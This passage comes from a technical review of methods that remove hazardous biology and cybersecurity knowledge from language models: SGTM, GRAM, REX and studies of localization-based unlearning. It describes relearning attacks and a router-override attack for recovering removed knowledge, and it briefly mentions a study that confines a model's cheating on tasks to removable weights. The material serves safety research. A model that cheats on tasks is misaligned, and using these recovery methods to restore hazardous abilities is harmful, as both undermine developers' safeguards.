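SGTM removed the most biology, and at any given level of error on the retained subjects it had a higher error on biology than either filter. As the middle column shows, it kept much more adjacent knowledge than the strict filter but lost much more than the weak one. A developer who cares most about keeping medical knowledge, and can tolerate the model retaining a little more biology, might reasonably choose the weak filter. The overall pattern was similar when Shilov and colleagues removed articles on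 warfare, with history, biography and transport as the adjacent subjects.

For the relearning test, they trained each model on an even mix of biology and other articles until its error on biology matched that of the unfiltered model:

| Method | Steps needed | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

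The Wikipedia data contained roughly 137 million biology tokens in total, so an attacker would have needed about two-thirds that much biology text. This is strong evidence that little usable biology knowledge survived in the remaining weights.

The SGTM model was slightly worse overall than the filtered models, which could also have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues checked this by starting from earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, chosen to match the SGTM model's error on general knowledge. In this comparison, the SGTM model relearned biology at about the same rate as the weakly filtered model, but its error fell faster at first, so they infer that part of the removal was superficial.

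### What the model knew before excision

A model trained this way could in principle be offered in two versions, a full one for trusted users and an excised one for everybody else. But with SGTM's default settings, even the full version of the Wikipedia model was weak in biology. Its compute penalty on biology was already 85% before excision, meaning it did only about as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Excision added only 14 percentage points, bringing the penalty to 99%, so the model had never learned most of the biology that SGTM appeared to remove, perhaps because 64 neurons per layer were too few or because the other weights could not adapt to biology texts.

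*DETER* (2026) pursues this weaker aim directly, using periodic suppression updates to the shared weights during pretraining, and neither reserves nor deletes any weights.

Loosening the masks improved the full model. Shilov and colleagues designated 256 neurons per block and let biology texts update the embeddings and the outgoing weights of the feed-forward layers. The penalty on biology was 30% before excision and 88% after, and the full model's other knowledge was nearly the same as an ordinary model's. This is much closer to a model with a removable part, but the excised version kept more biology than either filter left.

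### GRAM: one module per subject

GRAM is a joint project of the company AE Studio and Anthropic, designed from the start to give several versions of one model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add extra neurons to every feed-forward layer before training and group them into modules, one per subject. The layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

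where E₁ is the ordinary feed-forward layer, which is always active, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is switched on and 0 if it is off. No router chooses the modules. During training, the subject label of each batch decides which one takes part, and afterwards the developer decides. Attention heads and embeddings belong to the general weights, so GRAM, unlike SGTM, reserves no heads.

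Training proceeds as follows.

1. On a batch about virology, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from it. The general weights learn from it only with some probability, which was 50% in the main experiment.
2. On a batch of general text, the general weights make the prediction and learn. With a probability of 20% in the main experiment, a randomly chosen module joins in and learns too, which accustoms the model to having modules on or off.
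3. After training, switching a module off removes its contribution. Deleting its weights makes this permanent.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general weights as frozen while the model trains on texts about the target subjects. Roland and colleagues found in small models that this setting, the strictest, separates knowledge best but lowers performance elsewhere.

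They measure performance with a compute ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.6 means that it does as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. (SGTM's penalties come from a different calculation, based on the final errors of several models, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.)

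When the general weights never learned from target batches, the ratio was 0.90 on general text, 0.88 on a subject whose module was on, and 0.69 on subjects whose modules were off. When they always learned from those batches, the three ratios rose to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. The method still trades retention against forgetting, and the developer has to choose the balance before training begins.

### Stories, then real subjects

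The first full test used a model with 26 million weights and two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained a separate model on filtered data for each configuration. They also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the target texts. The relearning test used 128 stories per topic. The compute ratios were:

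| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matched filtering closely, and MaxEnt's effect almost disappeared with relearning. The ratios for removed topics are high even for filtering, because most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens can be learned from other stories. Turning off the alien module also changed the stories the model wrote. Given an opening in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his house, the model continued with a small glowing alien when the module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

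In a second, more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a specialised or private codebase. Each module was a tenth as wide as the ordinary feed-forward layer.

GRAM again came close to filtering on general text, the subjects it kept and those it removed. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five models in the comparison, whereas GRAM needed one. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but relearning mostly reversed MaxEnt. The relearning attack was fairly weak, using about half a million tokens per subject, or 1.3% of the text from which an ordinary model had learned that subject. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker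 to recover some of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

A simpler method did equally well in this test. It trains a model on general text alone and then trains a small LoRA adapter for each subject, so the target knowledge is never in the main weights. This suggests that masking gradients throughout pretraining may be unnecessary when every label is correct.

### Where the modules have an advantage

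When Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules at once, GRAM predicted virology texts as well as it did with the virology module alone, whereas the rival method got worse on every subject with all four of its adapters on. Because each module can be on or off, four modules give 16 possible configurations, which filtering would need 16 training runs to match. The experiments covered only the six configurations with no modules, one module or all four, so applying the results to the other ten is a plausible extrapolation.

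Missing labels made a larger difference. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data of a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and the adapter method had to treat the unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM kept all its modules on and let every weight learn from it. After the modules were removed, the compute ratio on the four subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both other methods. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

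Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption but did not investigate the mechanism directly. If they are right, this is a harder case than SGTM's, because any of four modules could have absorbed the knowledge in the unlabelled virology text. The labels were again missing at random, and they list labelling errors that depend on the text's content as an open question.

### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

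The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Larger models got more data, and the data on the four subjects together always equaled 1% of the general data. Only the virology module stayed on. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. For both methods, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, both before and after relearning.

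A likely reason, according to Roland and colleagues, is that a small model learns mostly general features of language, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model learns more of the specifics of a subject, which it can't learn without the relevant texts. The fixed amount of text in the relearning attack also became a smaller fraction of the training data.

Both trends are relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge in their online summary that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The absolute level matters more for preventing misuse, since an attacker cares about what the model can do.

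There is also less evidence for the largest models, with one run each at 2 and 5 billion weights. At 5 billion, GRAM's virology score was above the trend. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how the training code accumulated gradients, combined with settings they had tuned for the old code. They plotted a guess at the correct value beside the measured one. Gradient routing has been useful for a different purpose in models with up to 32 billion weights. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it to confine cheating on tasks to removable weights.

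### What the experiments leave open

None of these experiments removed a truly hazardous ability. Spanish, Wikipedia's biology articles and Lisp are stand-ins, and even the virology papers cover a field that is mostly harmless. Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words. Biology probably made up a larger share of the Wikipedia data than hazardous text would of a real training set, although GRAM's subjects were much rarer, at about 0.25% each.

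The SGTM and GRAM experiments measured knowledge only by prediction error. Shilov and colleagues considered their SGTM models too small to give meaningful results on the WMDP benchmark. Because an average can hide what happens on a few important tokens, both groups also looked at individual tokens. SGTM raised the error on many biology tokens, and the rise didn't come from a few extreme cases. In a few example sentences, GRAM raised the error mainly on specialist terms such as "latency" and "fission". These results are reassuring, but they don't show that a model would be unable to help someone carry out a procedure.

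GRAM's results also show less than SGTM's about what happens to adjacent knowledge. Roland and colleagues report general performance as an average over web text, code and papers, so a loss confined to medicine might barely change that average. They and Anthropic both accept that some target knowledge may overlap too much with the rest for any method to separate it cleanly.

Removing knowledge from a model's weights doesn't stop a user from supplying it in a prompt. A reply to a reader under Roland and colleagues' post gives two reasons to remove it anyway: a company serving a closed model could watch for such prompts, and rebuilding the knowledge takes the attacker effort. The first reason no longer applies once the weights are public.

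If a new danger is discovered after training, there is no module for it, and the relevant knowledge is already spread through the general weights. Nobody has established whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

Training from scratch is the most restrictive requirement, because it excludes every existing model. Masking gradients only during further training is no substitute. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied SGTM's masking rule to a trained model with newly added weights, and the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the researchers deleted those weights. The rule keeps new target texts from changing the original weights, but it doesn't remove what those weights have already learned.

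## Moving knowledge already learned into removable experts: REX

REX (Relocating into Removable Experts) tries to separate knowledge in a model that has already been trained, whereas SGTM and GRAM build in the separation during pretraining. Jin, Ma and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced it in October 2026, in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They add new blocks to the model, try to move hazardous knowledge into them, and delete them before release. After ordinary fine-tuning, the resulting models score much lower on hazardous biology than models edited with rival methods. However, deleting the new blocks accounts for less than half of the initial drop in score, and most of the rest comes from a final round of RMU.

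### Why the structure allows deletion

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of a layer's many experts. It scores them by multiplying the token's internal state x by a matrix W_r, which has one row per expert. The layer then selects the K experts with the highest scores and returns

y = Σ g_i E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i, the weights g_i come from the scores and add up to 1, and the sum covers only the selected experts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the models in the REX experiments, has 40 such layers with 256 experts each, and the router selects eight of them for each token. A shared expert also processes every token.

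To delete an expert, a developer removes its weights and its row of W_r. If a token would not have selected that expert, the layer's output for that token stays exactly the same. If it would have, the next-highest-scoring expert replaces it. Deletion can still indirectly affect tokens that would not have selected the expert, because attention layers carry information from tokens that would have.

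*DEMix Layers* (2021) had already tried removing subjects in this way, using a small language model with one expert for each of eight kinds of text, such as legal or medical documents. Switching off the matching expert raised the average perplexity on that kind of text from 18.2 to 28.5, close to the 30.6 of a model that had never trained on it. The paper warns that this doesn't guarantee complete forgetting, because all subjects share the attention layers and embeddings. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), the owners of private datasets each train their own expert, which users of the combined model can include or leave out.

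Both designs assign subjects to experts during training. In ordinary mixture-of-experts models, the router learns how to divide text among the experts, and this division follows subjects only loosely. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined six such models to find the neurons that contribute most to different kinds of text, including medicine, mathematics and code. Between 13% and 23% of the experts held more than their share of the neurons specific to one kind of text, and together they held 66% to 83% of those neurons. These experts also processed other kinds of text, so deleting them would damage other knowledge and still miss between a sixth and a third of the specific neurons.

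Deleting existing experts does have some effect. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) removed the experts specific to science from a large model. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 70.9% to 59.1%, while its score on a mathematics competition rose slightly. But 59.1% is far above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Unlearning within the existing experts

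Before REX, researchers mostly tried to edit a model's existing experts. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that standard unlearning methods worked badly on mixture-of-experts models. Gradient ascent lowered the WMDP score of Qwen1.5-MoE from 41.9% to 29.5%, but it also lowered MMLU from 59.8% to 33.9%. During training, the router gradually shifted the forget texts from the experts that originally handled them to others that held little of the target knowledge, and training then damaged those other experts. Freezing the router did not prevent this, because changes in earlier layers also change the router's input.

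SEUF finds the expert in the whole model that receives the most weight on forget texts. It changes only that expert and its router row, about 0.06% of the model's weights, and adds a loss that keeps the router selecting it. With SEUF, gradient ascent reached almost the same WMDP score, 29.9%, and an MMLU score of 50.1%.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRIP* that the target knowledge may survive in the other experts that the model uses for forget texts. An attacker who has the weights can override an edited router and force the model to use the experts it now avoids. GRIP lets every expert change and restricts the router instead, with a null-space condition similar to AlphaEdit's. A router update must leave an expert's score unchanged on the retain texts already routed to it, and must not raise the score enough to route other retain texts there. GRIP enforces this only approximately,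 but it reduced the knowledge recovered by such an attack from 11% to 3%.

The retain term has a related problem. In *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed that forget texts rely heavily on a few experts that retain texts seldom activate. Training on retain texts therefore does little to protect the other knowledge stored in those experts. To address this, they give more weight to the retain tokens that do reach those experts.

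These methods all edit experts that stay in the released model, so they still have to separate target knowledge from retained knowledge inside each expert.

### How REX tries to move the knowledge

REX needs a set of target texts and a set of general texts. Jin and colleagues used the biology and cybersecurity collections published with WMDP as target texts, and educational web pages as general texts. The procedure has six steps.

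1. **Copy.** Measure how often the router selects each expert on target texts and on general texts, and subtract the second frequency from the first. In each layer, copy the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their router rows. Then scale the originals down by a fixed factor, between 0.3 and 0.7 depending on the model and subject.
2. **Mask gradients.** Continue training on both sets. Target texts can update only the new experts and general texts only the original ones, while both can update the router. Everything else stays frozen, including attention layers and shared experts.
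3. **Exclude.** On general texts, set the new experts' scores to minus infinity before the router makes its selection, so that the model has to manage without them.
4. **Steer the router.** Add two losses that send target tokens to the new experts and keep general tokens away from them.
5. **Excise.** Delete the new experts and their router rows, and store them privately.
6. **Clean up.** Apply RMU to the expert networks that remain in three early layers.

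The subtraction in the first step avoids copying experts that the router selects often on all kinds of text. Suppose the router selects one expert on 60% of biology tokens and 55% of general tokens, and another on 30% of biology tokens and 4% of general tokens. The second expert is the better choice because its difference is 26 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first.

REX scales the original experts down because at full strength they would compete with their copies for the target tokens. It doesn't set them to zero because that would severely damage the model's general abilities. Jin and colleagues expect the target knowledge in the original experts to fade during the training that follows, because only general texts update them.

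The two routing losses control different things. Let z be the average share of the weight g that goes to the new experts. For most of the models and subjects, the mass loss is proportional to

max(0, 0.75 − z) on target texts, and max(0, z − 0.02) on general texts

This keeps the share high on target texts and low on general ones. But a new expert can have a tiny share and still be among the eight that a general token selects. The rank loss addresses this case:

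max(0, 0.1 − (s − h))

Here, s is the score of the eighth-ranked original expert and h is the highest score of any new expert. If s is 2.0, the loss is zero only when every new expert scores 1.9 or less.

After this training, the new experts received 65% to 76% of the routing weight on biology texts, up from 17% to 27% at the start. They received only 35% to 47% on cybersecurity texts, perhaps because the cybersecurity collection had only about 7 million tokens of target text, compared with around 160 million for biology. Their share on general texts stayed far lower, although it reached 20% on one model, Intern-S2, which was ten times the intended ceiling.

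### Results on three models

Jin and colleagues tested Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4 and Intern-S2, a model designed for scientific work. They removed biology and cybersecurity in separate runs. To see whether the removal lasts, they put the deleted experts back, fine-tuned the whole model on 250 million tokens of general instruction data, and deleted the experts again. They had taken the life-science material out of this data. The WMDP scores were:

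| Model and subject | Original | REX, new experts present | REX, new experts deleted | Deleted, after fine-tuning | RMU, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% → 78.3% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% → 82.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 46.5% | 28.2% | 27.3% | 27.5% → 40.6% |
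| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% | 29.8% | 35.7% → 51.2% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 38.9% | 29.4% | 34.0% | 26.8% → 35.7% |

Before fine-tuning, REX did about as well as the best of nine other methods. After fine-tuning, it had the lowest score in all six cases, excluding methods that had severely damaged the model. Its score was 33.2 points below the next-lowest for biology on Qwen3.5, but only 1.5 points below for cybersecurity on Gemma 4.

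The removal of biology knowledge was least robust in Intern-S2, where fine-tuning raised the score from 29.6% to 55.0% and undid nearly half of the removal. Intern-S2's new experts also received the largest share of general text of any model's, but whether that caused the rebound is unknown.

On Qwen3.5, the whole procedure lowered the MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%, a loss of 5.2 points, while RMU alone caused no loss. Deleting the biology experts accounted for 2.9 of those points, and the earlier steps accounted for the rest. Comparing the model with and without its new experts therefore understates the loss of general knowledge. The loss was larger on another general test, the school word problems of GSM8K. Deleting Gemma 4's cybersecurity experts lowered that score from 63.1% to 53.6%, and this 9.5-point drop was as large as the drop in the cybersecurity score. Fine-tuning later repaired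 most of the damage to GSM8K.

### What the new experts contribute

Jin and colleagues tested whether deleting any set of experts would have the same effect by removing an equal number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2, before the cleanup step. The biology score averaged 78.9% over five random choices, compared with 79.4% with nothing deleted and 64.3% with the new experts deleted.

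This rules out the number of deleted experts as the explanation, but it is an easy test to pass. Eight random experts out of 256 normally receive about 3% of the routing, whereas the new experts receive most of it on biology texts. A harder control, which the paper doesn't include, would delete the original experts that biology texts use most, without moving any knowledge first.

The researchers also left out parts of the training on Intern-S2, again measuring biology before cleanup:

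| Training | New experts present | New experts deleted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.4% | 64.3% | 15.1 |
| Without excluding new experts on general texts | 80.7% | 65.9% | 14.8 |
| Without the routing losses | 84.0% | 70.2% | 13.8 |
| Gradient masking only | 84.2% | 68.4% | 15.8 |

After the experts were deleted, the model trained with SGTM's gradient masking alone scored about four points higher on biology than the model trained with the full method. But deletion removed slightly more with masking alone (15.8 points) than with the full method (15.1). The full method ended lower because its model already knew less biology before deletion. So the additional steps seem to have made the whole model forget a little, and there is no sign that they moved more knowledge into the removable part. These are single runs, and differences of a point or two may be chance.

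"Relocation" also overstates what happened in some of the other runs. According to the paper's list of settings, the new experts had a learning rate of zero in four of the six cases, including both on Qwen3.5. They remained copies of the original experts with a little random noise added, and the target texts could train only the router. In these cases, REX copied part of the model, routed biology or cybersecurity text to the copy, and weakened the originals.

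### Excision or cleanup?

The cleanup step makes it possible to ask how much of the final result comes from separation. Jin and colleagues ran the same cleanup on the original model, with no new experts, and compared different ways of fine-tuning. For biology, the scores were:

| Procedure | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Excision only | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
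| Cleanup only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Excision and cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Cleanup only, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Excision and cleanup, then fine-tuning without the new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Excision and cleanup, then fine-tuning with the new experts put back and deleted again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Together, the steps up to and including excision lowered the score by 8.7 to 20.3 points. The cleanup then lowered it by another 30.5 to 36.6 points by removing knowledge that had remained in the weights the developer keeps. The cleanup therefore accounted for most of the drop on every model, and about four-fifths of it on Gemma 4.

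On Qwen3.5, adding the new experts back to the cleaned model raises its biology score by 48.4 points, from 32.4% to 80.8%, and Jin and colleagues conclude that the target knowledge is stored in those experts. But adding the same experts before the cleanup raised the score by only 18.9 points. The cleanup didn't change these experts, so they can't have gained knowledge in between. They may contain a second copy of knowledge that the cleanup erased from the other weights. Or the knowledge may still be in the other weights, and the new experts may let biology tokens bypass the disturbance that RMU introduces in the early layers.

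The fine-tuning results support the second explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned the excised and cleaned Qwen3.5 directly, its score returned to 63.0%, compared with 62.9% before the cleanup. Intern-S2 returned to 64.6%, compared with 64.3%. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, so the fine-tuning probably undid the suppression rather than teaching the models that much biology. On Gemma 4, fine-tuning reversed only about 60% of the cleanup's effect, and the cleanup also held up better for cybersecurity.

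The effect of excision lasted better. After fine-tuning, the models that had gone through both excision and cleanup scored about 16 points lower than those with cleanup alone. Separating some of the knowledge therefore helped, although the gain was much smaller than 48.4 points.

Putting the new experts back during fine-tuning lowered the final biology scores by a further 9.6 to 20.2 points. Jin and colleagues explain that the router sends biology-related tokens to the new experts, so most of what the model learns from those tokens is removed with those experts. The same routing may also help preserve the cleanup, since training on biology-related tokens would do little to repair the disturbed experts if those tokens bypass them.

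Only someone who has the deleted experts can fine-tune in this way. Anyone who downloads the public model has to train it without them, and in the experiment closest to that situation, Qwen3.5 reached 63.0%, not 42.8%. The paper doesn't test further training of the finished public model, or relearning from biology texts, which would be a harsher test than training on general instruction data.

A second report from the same laboratory, *Safin-1.5* (Safin Team, 2026), found nearly the same pattern on another model with 35 billion weights. This time one set of 16 new experts per layer held both subjects. The biology score fell from 82.6% to 36.2%. After fine-tuning, it was 40.8% if the researchers had put the experts back first and 64.0% if not. With the same cleanup alone, it was 81.7%. The corresponding cybersecurity scores were 32.5%, 41.8% and 47.2%.

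### The biology that leaves with the target

Most of the harm to MMLU fell on adjacent knowledge. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions, but Jin and colleagues found that they accounted for 57% to 75% of the total fall in score. Accuracy on these subjects, before any fine-tuning, dropped by about 20 points on every model:

| Model | Biology and health subjects | All other subjects |
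|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9% → 66.9% | 81.7% → 79.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7% → 68.2% | 84.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5% → 59.8% | 73.1% → 70.3% |

The cybersecurity runs similarly lowered scores by 15 to 23 points in four computer science subjects. Those subjects make up only 3% of MMLU questions, so the drops barely change the overall score.

Jin and colleagues present this as a sign that the model keeps its general ability and loses mainly knowledge close to the target. But a developer who wants to remove hazardous biology and keep medicine most needs to protect that nearby knowledge. REX has no step that distinguishes hazardous biology from medicine. It chooses experts by comparing biology texts with general web pages, so it selects experts used for biology as a whole.

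On Intern-S2, the cleanup alone lowered the score on biology and health subjects only to 85.8%, and the WMDP score to 33.3%. The full method lowered WMDP by another 3.7 points, but it also lowered the biology and health score by another 17.6. On Gemma 4, by contrast, a separately tuned version of RMU lowered the biology and health score about as much as REX did.

The trade-off on Intern-S2 looks better after fine-tuning. The model with cleanup alone regained nearly all of its WMDP score, while the REX model scored 55.0%. The REX model's score on adjacent subjects also recovered to 76.8%. Some of the harmless biology knowledge returned along with the target knowledge, even though the fine-tuning data contained neither.

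## Controlled tests of whether location and overlap matter

REX copies the experts that biology texts use most, and ROME edits a layer chosen by causal tracing. Both assume that an edit does less harm if it changes the part of the model that holds the target knowledge. Most separation methods also assume that overlap between target and retained knowledge causes the damage. Both assumptions are hard to test in an ordinary model, because researchers don't know for certain where it stores a fact and can't control how much the target and retained knowledge overlap.

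Since 2025, researchers have trained models in which they control where knowledge is stored or how much the knowledge to be removed overlaps with the knowledge to be kept. The results support the assumption about overlap better than the one about location. Knowing where the knowledge is stored seems to do little to improve the usual retain-forget trade-off, although it may help make removal last.

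### How methods choose what to change

Localization is the search for the parts of a model that hold some piece of knowledge. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, do it weight by weight. They first tried a pruning method, which picks out the weights that matter most to the model in general. Forgetting got sharply worse as the selection shrank, so they designed a score that takes the forget set into account. It estimates how much the forget loss would change if one weight grew or shrank slightly, given that the model must still do well on the retain set. In the simplified form that later researchers used, the score of weight i is

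s_i = θ_i g_f,i − g_r,i g_f,i / γ

where θ_i is the weight, g_f,i and g_r,i are the gradients of the forget and retain losses, and γ is an estimate of the retain loss's average curvature. The first term is the direct effect of rescaling the weight, and the second corrects for the retain set. Any unlearning method can then train only the weights that score highly.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, object that a single score mixes weights used only for the target knowledge with weights also used for the knowledge to be kept. A circuit is a small part of the model that reproduces its behaviour on some task, and CLUE extracts one for the forget set and one for the retain set. It also identifies which parts become active only if all their inputs are active (AND gates) and which need only one active input (OR gates). CLUE then writes both circuits as one logical formula, in which 1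 means "keep this part" and 0 means "change it", and requires the forget circuit to output 0 and the retain circuit to output 1. A solver looks for values that satisfy the formula.

Suppose the forget circuit needs both A and B, and the retain circuit needs both B and C. Changing A and keeping B and C solves the problem, so A is what the paper calls a forget neuron. Now suppose that either A or B is enough to produce the target answer. Both would have to change, but the retain circuit still needs B. No solution exists, and B is a conflict neuron. CLUE trains the forget neurons on the forget loss alone, then trains the conflict neurons on the forget and retain losses together. (These "neurons" are the nodes of the circuits, which include whole feed-forward layers and the matrices of attention heads.)

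The neuron counts suggest a great deal of overlap. With WMDP's cybersecurity questions as the forget set, CLUE marked about 48% of the neurons in Zephyr for change. When the retain set was a sentiment classification task, conflict neurons made up 44.2% of the model's neurons and forget neurons only 3.7%. So more than nine-tenths of the neurons marked for change were shared with a task that has no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

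CLUE lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 55.5% to 26.7%, and WAGLE lowered it to 29.2%. Accuracy on the sentiment task rose from 72.7% to 91.0% with CLUE and to 77.1% with WAGLE, so the retain term taught the model the task as well as protecting its existing ability. Neither method protected much beyond the retain set, since average accuracy on seven other tasks fell from 62.4% to 38.8% with CLUE and to 38.4% with WAGLE.

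In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) choose which parts of a model to edit by their stage of computation. Earlier interpretability research had suggested that a model recalls a fact in two main stages. First, some feed-forward layers look up what the model knows about the subject and add it to the internal state. Later parts then extract the relevant attribute and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and similar methods measure effects on the final answer, so Guo and colleagues expected them to favour the extraction stage. They wanted to edit the lookup stage instead, so that the old fact would never enter the internal state.

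To find the lookup layers for facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained linear probes to read the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. This method doesn't work for facts with many possible answers, so for those they first traced which parts of the model write the answer directly, and then which feed-forward layers feed those parts.

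### Random weights did as well

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared localization methods with random selection. They fine-tuned two models on TOFU's invented authors, then used NPO to unlearn 10% of those authors. Each localization method ranked the feed-forward layers' value vectors (the outgoing weights of single neurons), and NPO could change only the top 10%. One method, Activations, favours the neurons most strongly activated by the texts to be forgotten. Another, MemFlex, selects vectors whose forget gradient is large and points in a different direction from the retain gradient.

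To avoid comparing methods at one arbitrary stopping point, Lee and colleagues mixed the original and unlearned weights in 21 proportions, which traces a whole curve from no forgetting to nearly complete forgetting. Their main score is the area under that curve, calculated from extraction strength, and a higher score means a better trade-off:

| Vectors changed | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
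| Random 10% | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

WAGLE was designed to score single weights, so scoring whole vectors might have put it at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with WAGLE's original procedure, which changes the top 80% of the weights and so does not pick out a very narrow location. WAGLE scored 0.532, and a random selection of 80% scored 0.536. In two other variations, WAGLE led by 0.005, but the model edited with WAGLE forgot less than the one edited with the random selection when both kept 95% of their usefulness.

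These results could simply mean that the localization methods look in the wrong place. To rule that out, Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge themselves:

1. Fine-tune a model on the retain set, with all weights free to change. This model has never seen the forget set, so it is the ideal result of unlearning.
2. Pick 10% of the value vectors at random and train only those on the forget set.
3. Unlearn the forget set by changing either the same vectors (the "oracle" condition) or a different random 10%.

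They ran this test with four unlearning methods on both models, using five random selections each. The average scores for the two conditions never differed by more than 0.007, and sometimes the wrong vectors did slightly better. No difference was statistically significant. A similar test on invented personal records gave the same result.

Lee and colleagues also tried a more direct objective, training the chosen vectors to make every feed-forward layer's output match that of the ideal model. The match was about as close with the wrong vectors as with the right ones. They conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on one fixed set of weights.

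This is good evidence about the trade-off as researchers usually measure it, but much weaker evidence about removal. When training changes only the wrong vectors, the right ones stay frozen and keep everything they learned from the forget set. The other vectors can only cancel the effect of that knowledge. The equal scores therefore show that neither extraction strength nor the layer outputs can distinguish cancelling a fact from erasing it. The study did not include a relearning test.

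The oracle condition also had less of an advantage than its name suggests, because the model already used the 10% of vectors that received the target knowledge for everything else it knew, so changing them was no safer for retained knowledge than changing any other 10%.

### Planting private data in known weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, also planted knowledge in known weights, then checked whether unlearning methods find those weights. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. The people formed six groups, and gradient masking let texts about each group update only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. Ordinary text could update all the eligible weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set, so the details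 to be removed and those to be kept were in different weights from the start. The models did not memorise enough when each group's texts could update only 1% or 2% of the eligible weights.

Precision here is the probability that a method's changes single out a weight that holds target details over a weight that doesn't. Changing weights without regard to location gives 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues calculated the score in several ways and gave each method its best result. They also included an oracle, which is gradient ascent with a retain term, confined to the right weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, the results were:

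| Method | Precision | Forget answers reproduced | Retained answers reproduced | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |

The middle columns give the share of each answer's tokens that the model still got right. SimNPO made the model forget most of the addresses, although its changes were barely concentrated in the weights that held them. This fits the finding by Lee and colleagues that many different sets of weights work for unlearning. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle lowered it by at most 1.5.

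The oracle's success doesn't establish that localization helps, because the oracle differs from the other methods in its loss and settings as well as in the weights it may change. Boglioni and colleagues did not run the same loss on an equally large random set of weights. In the earlier study, that control removed the advantage.

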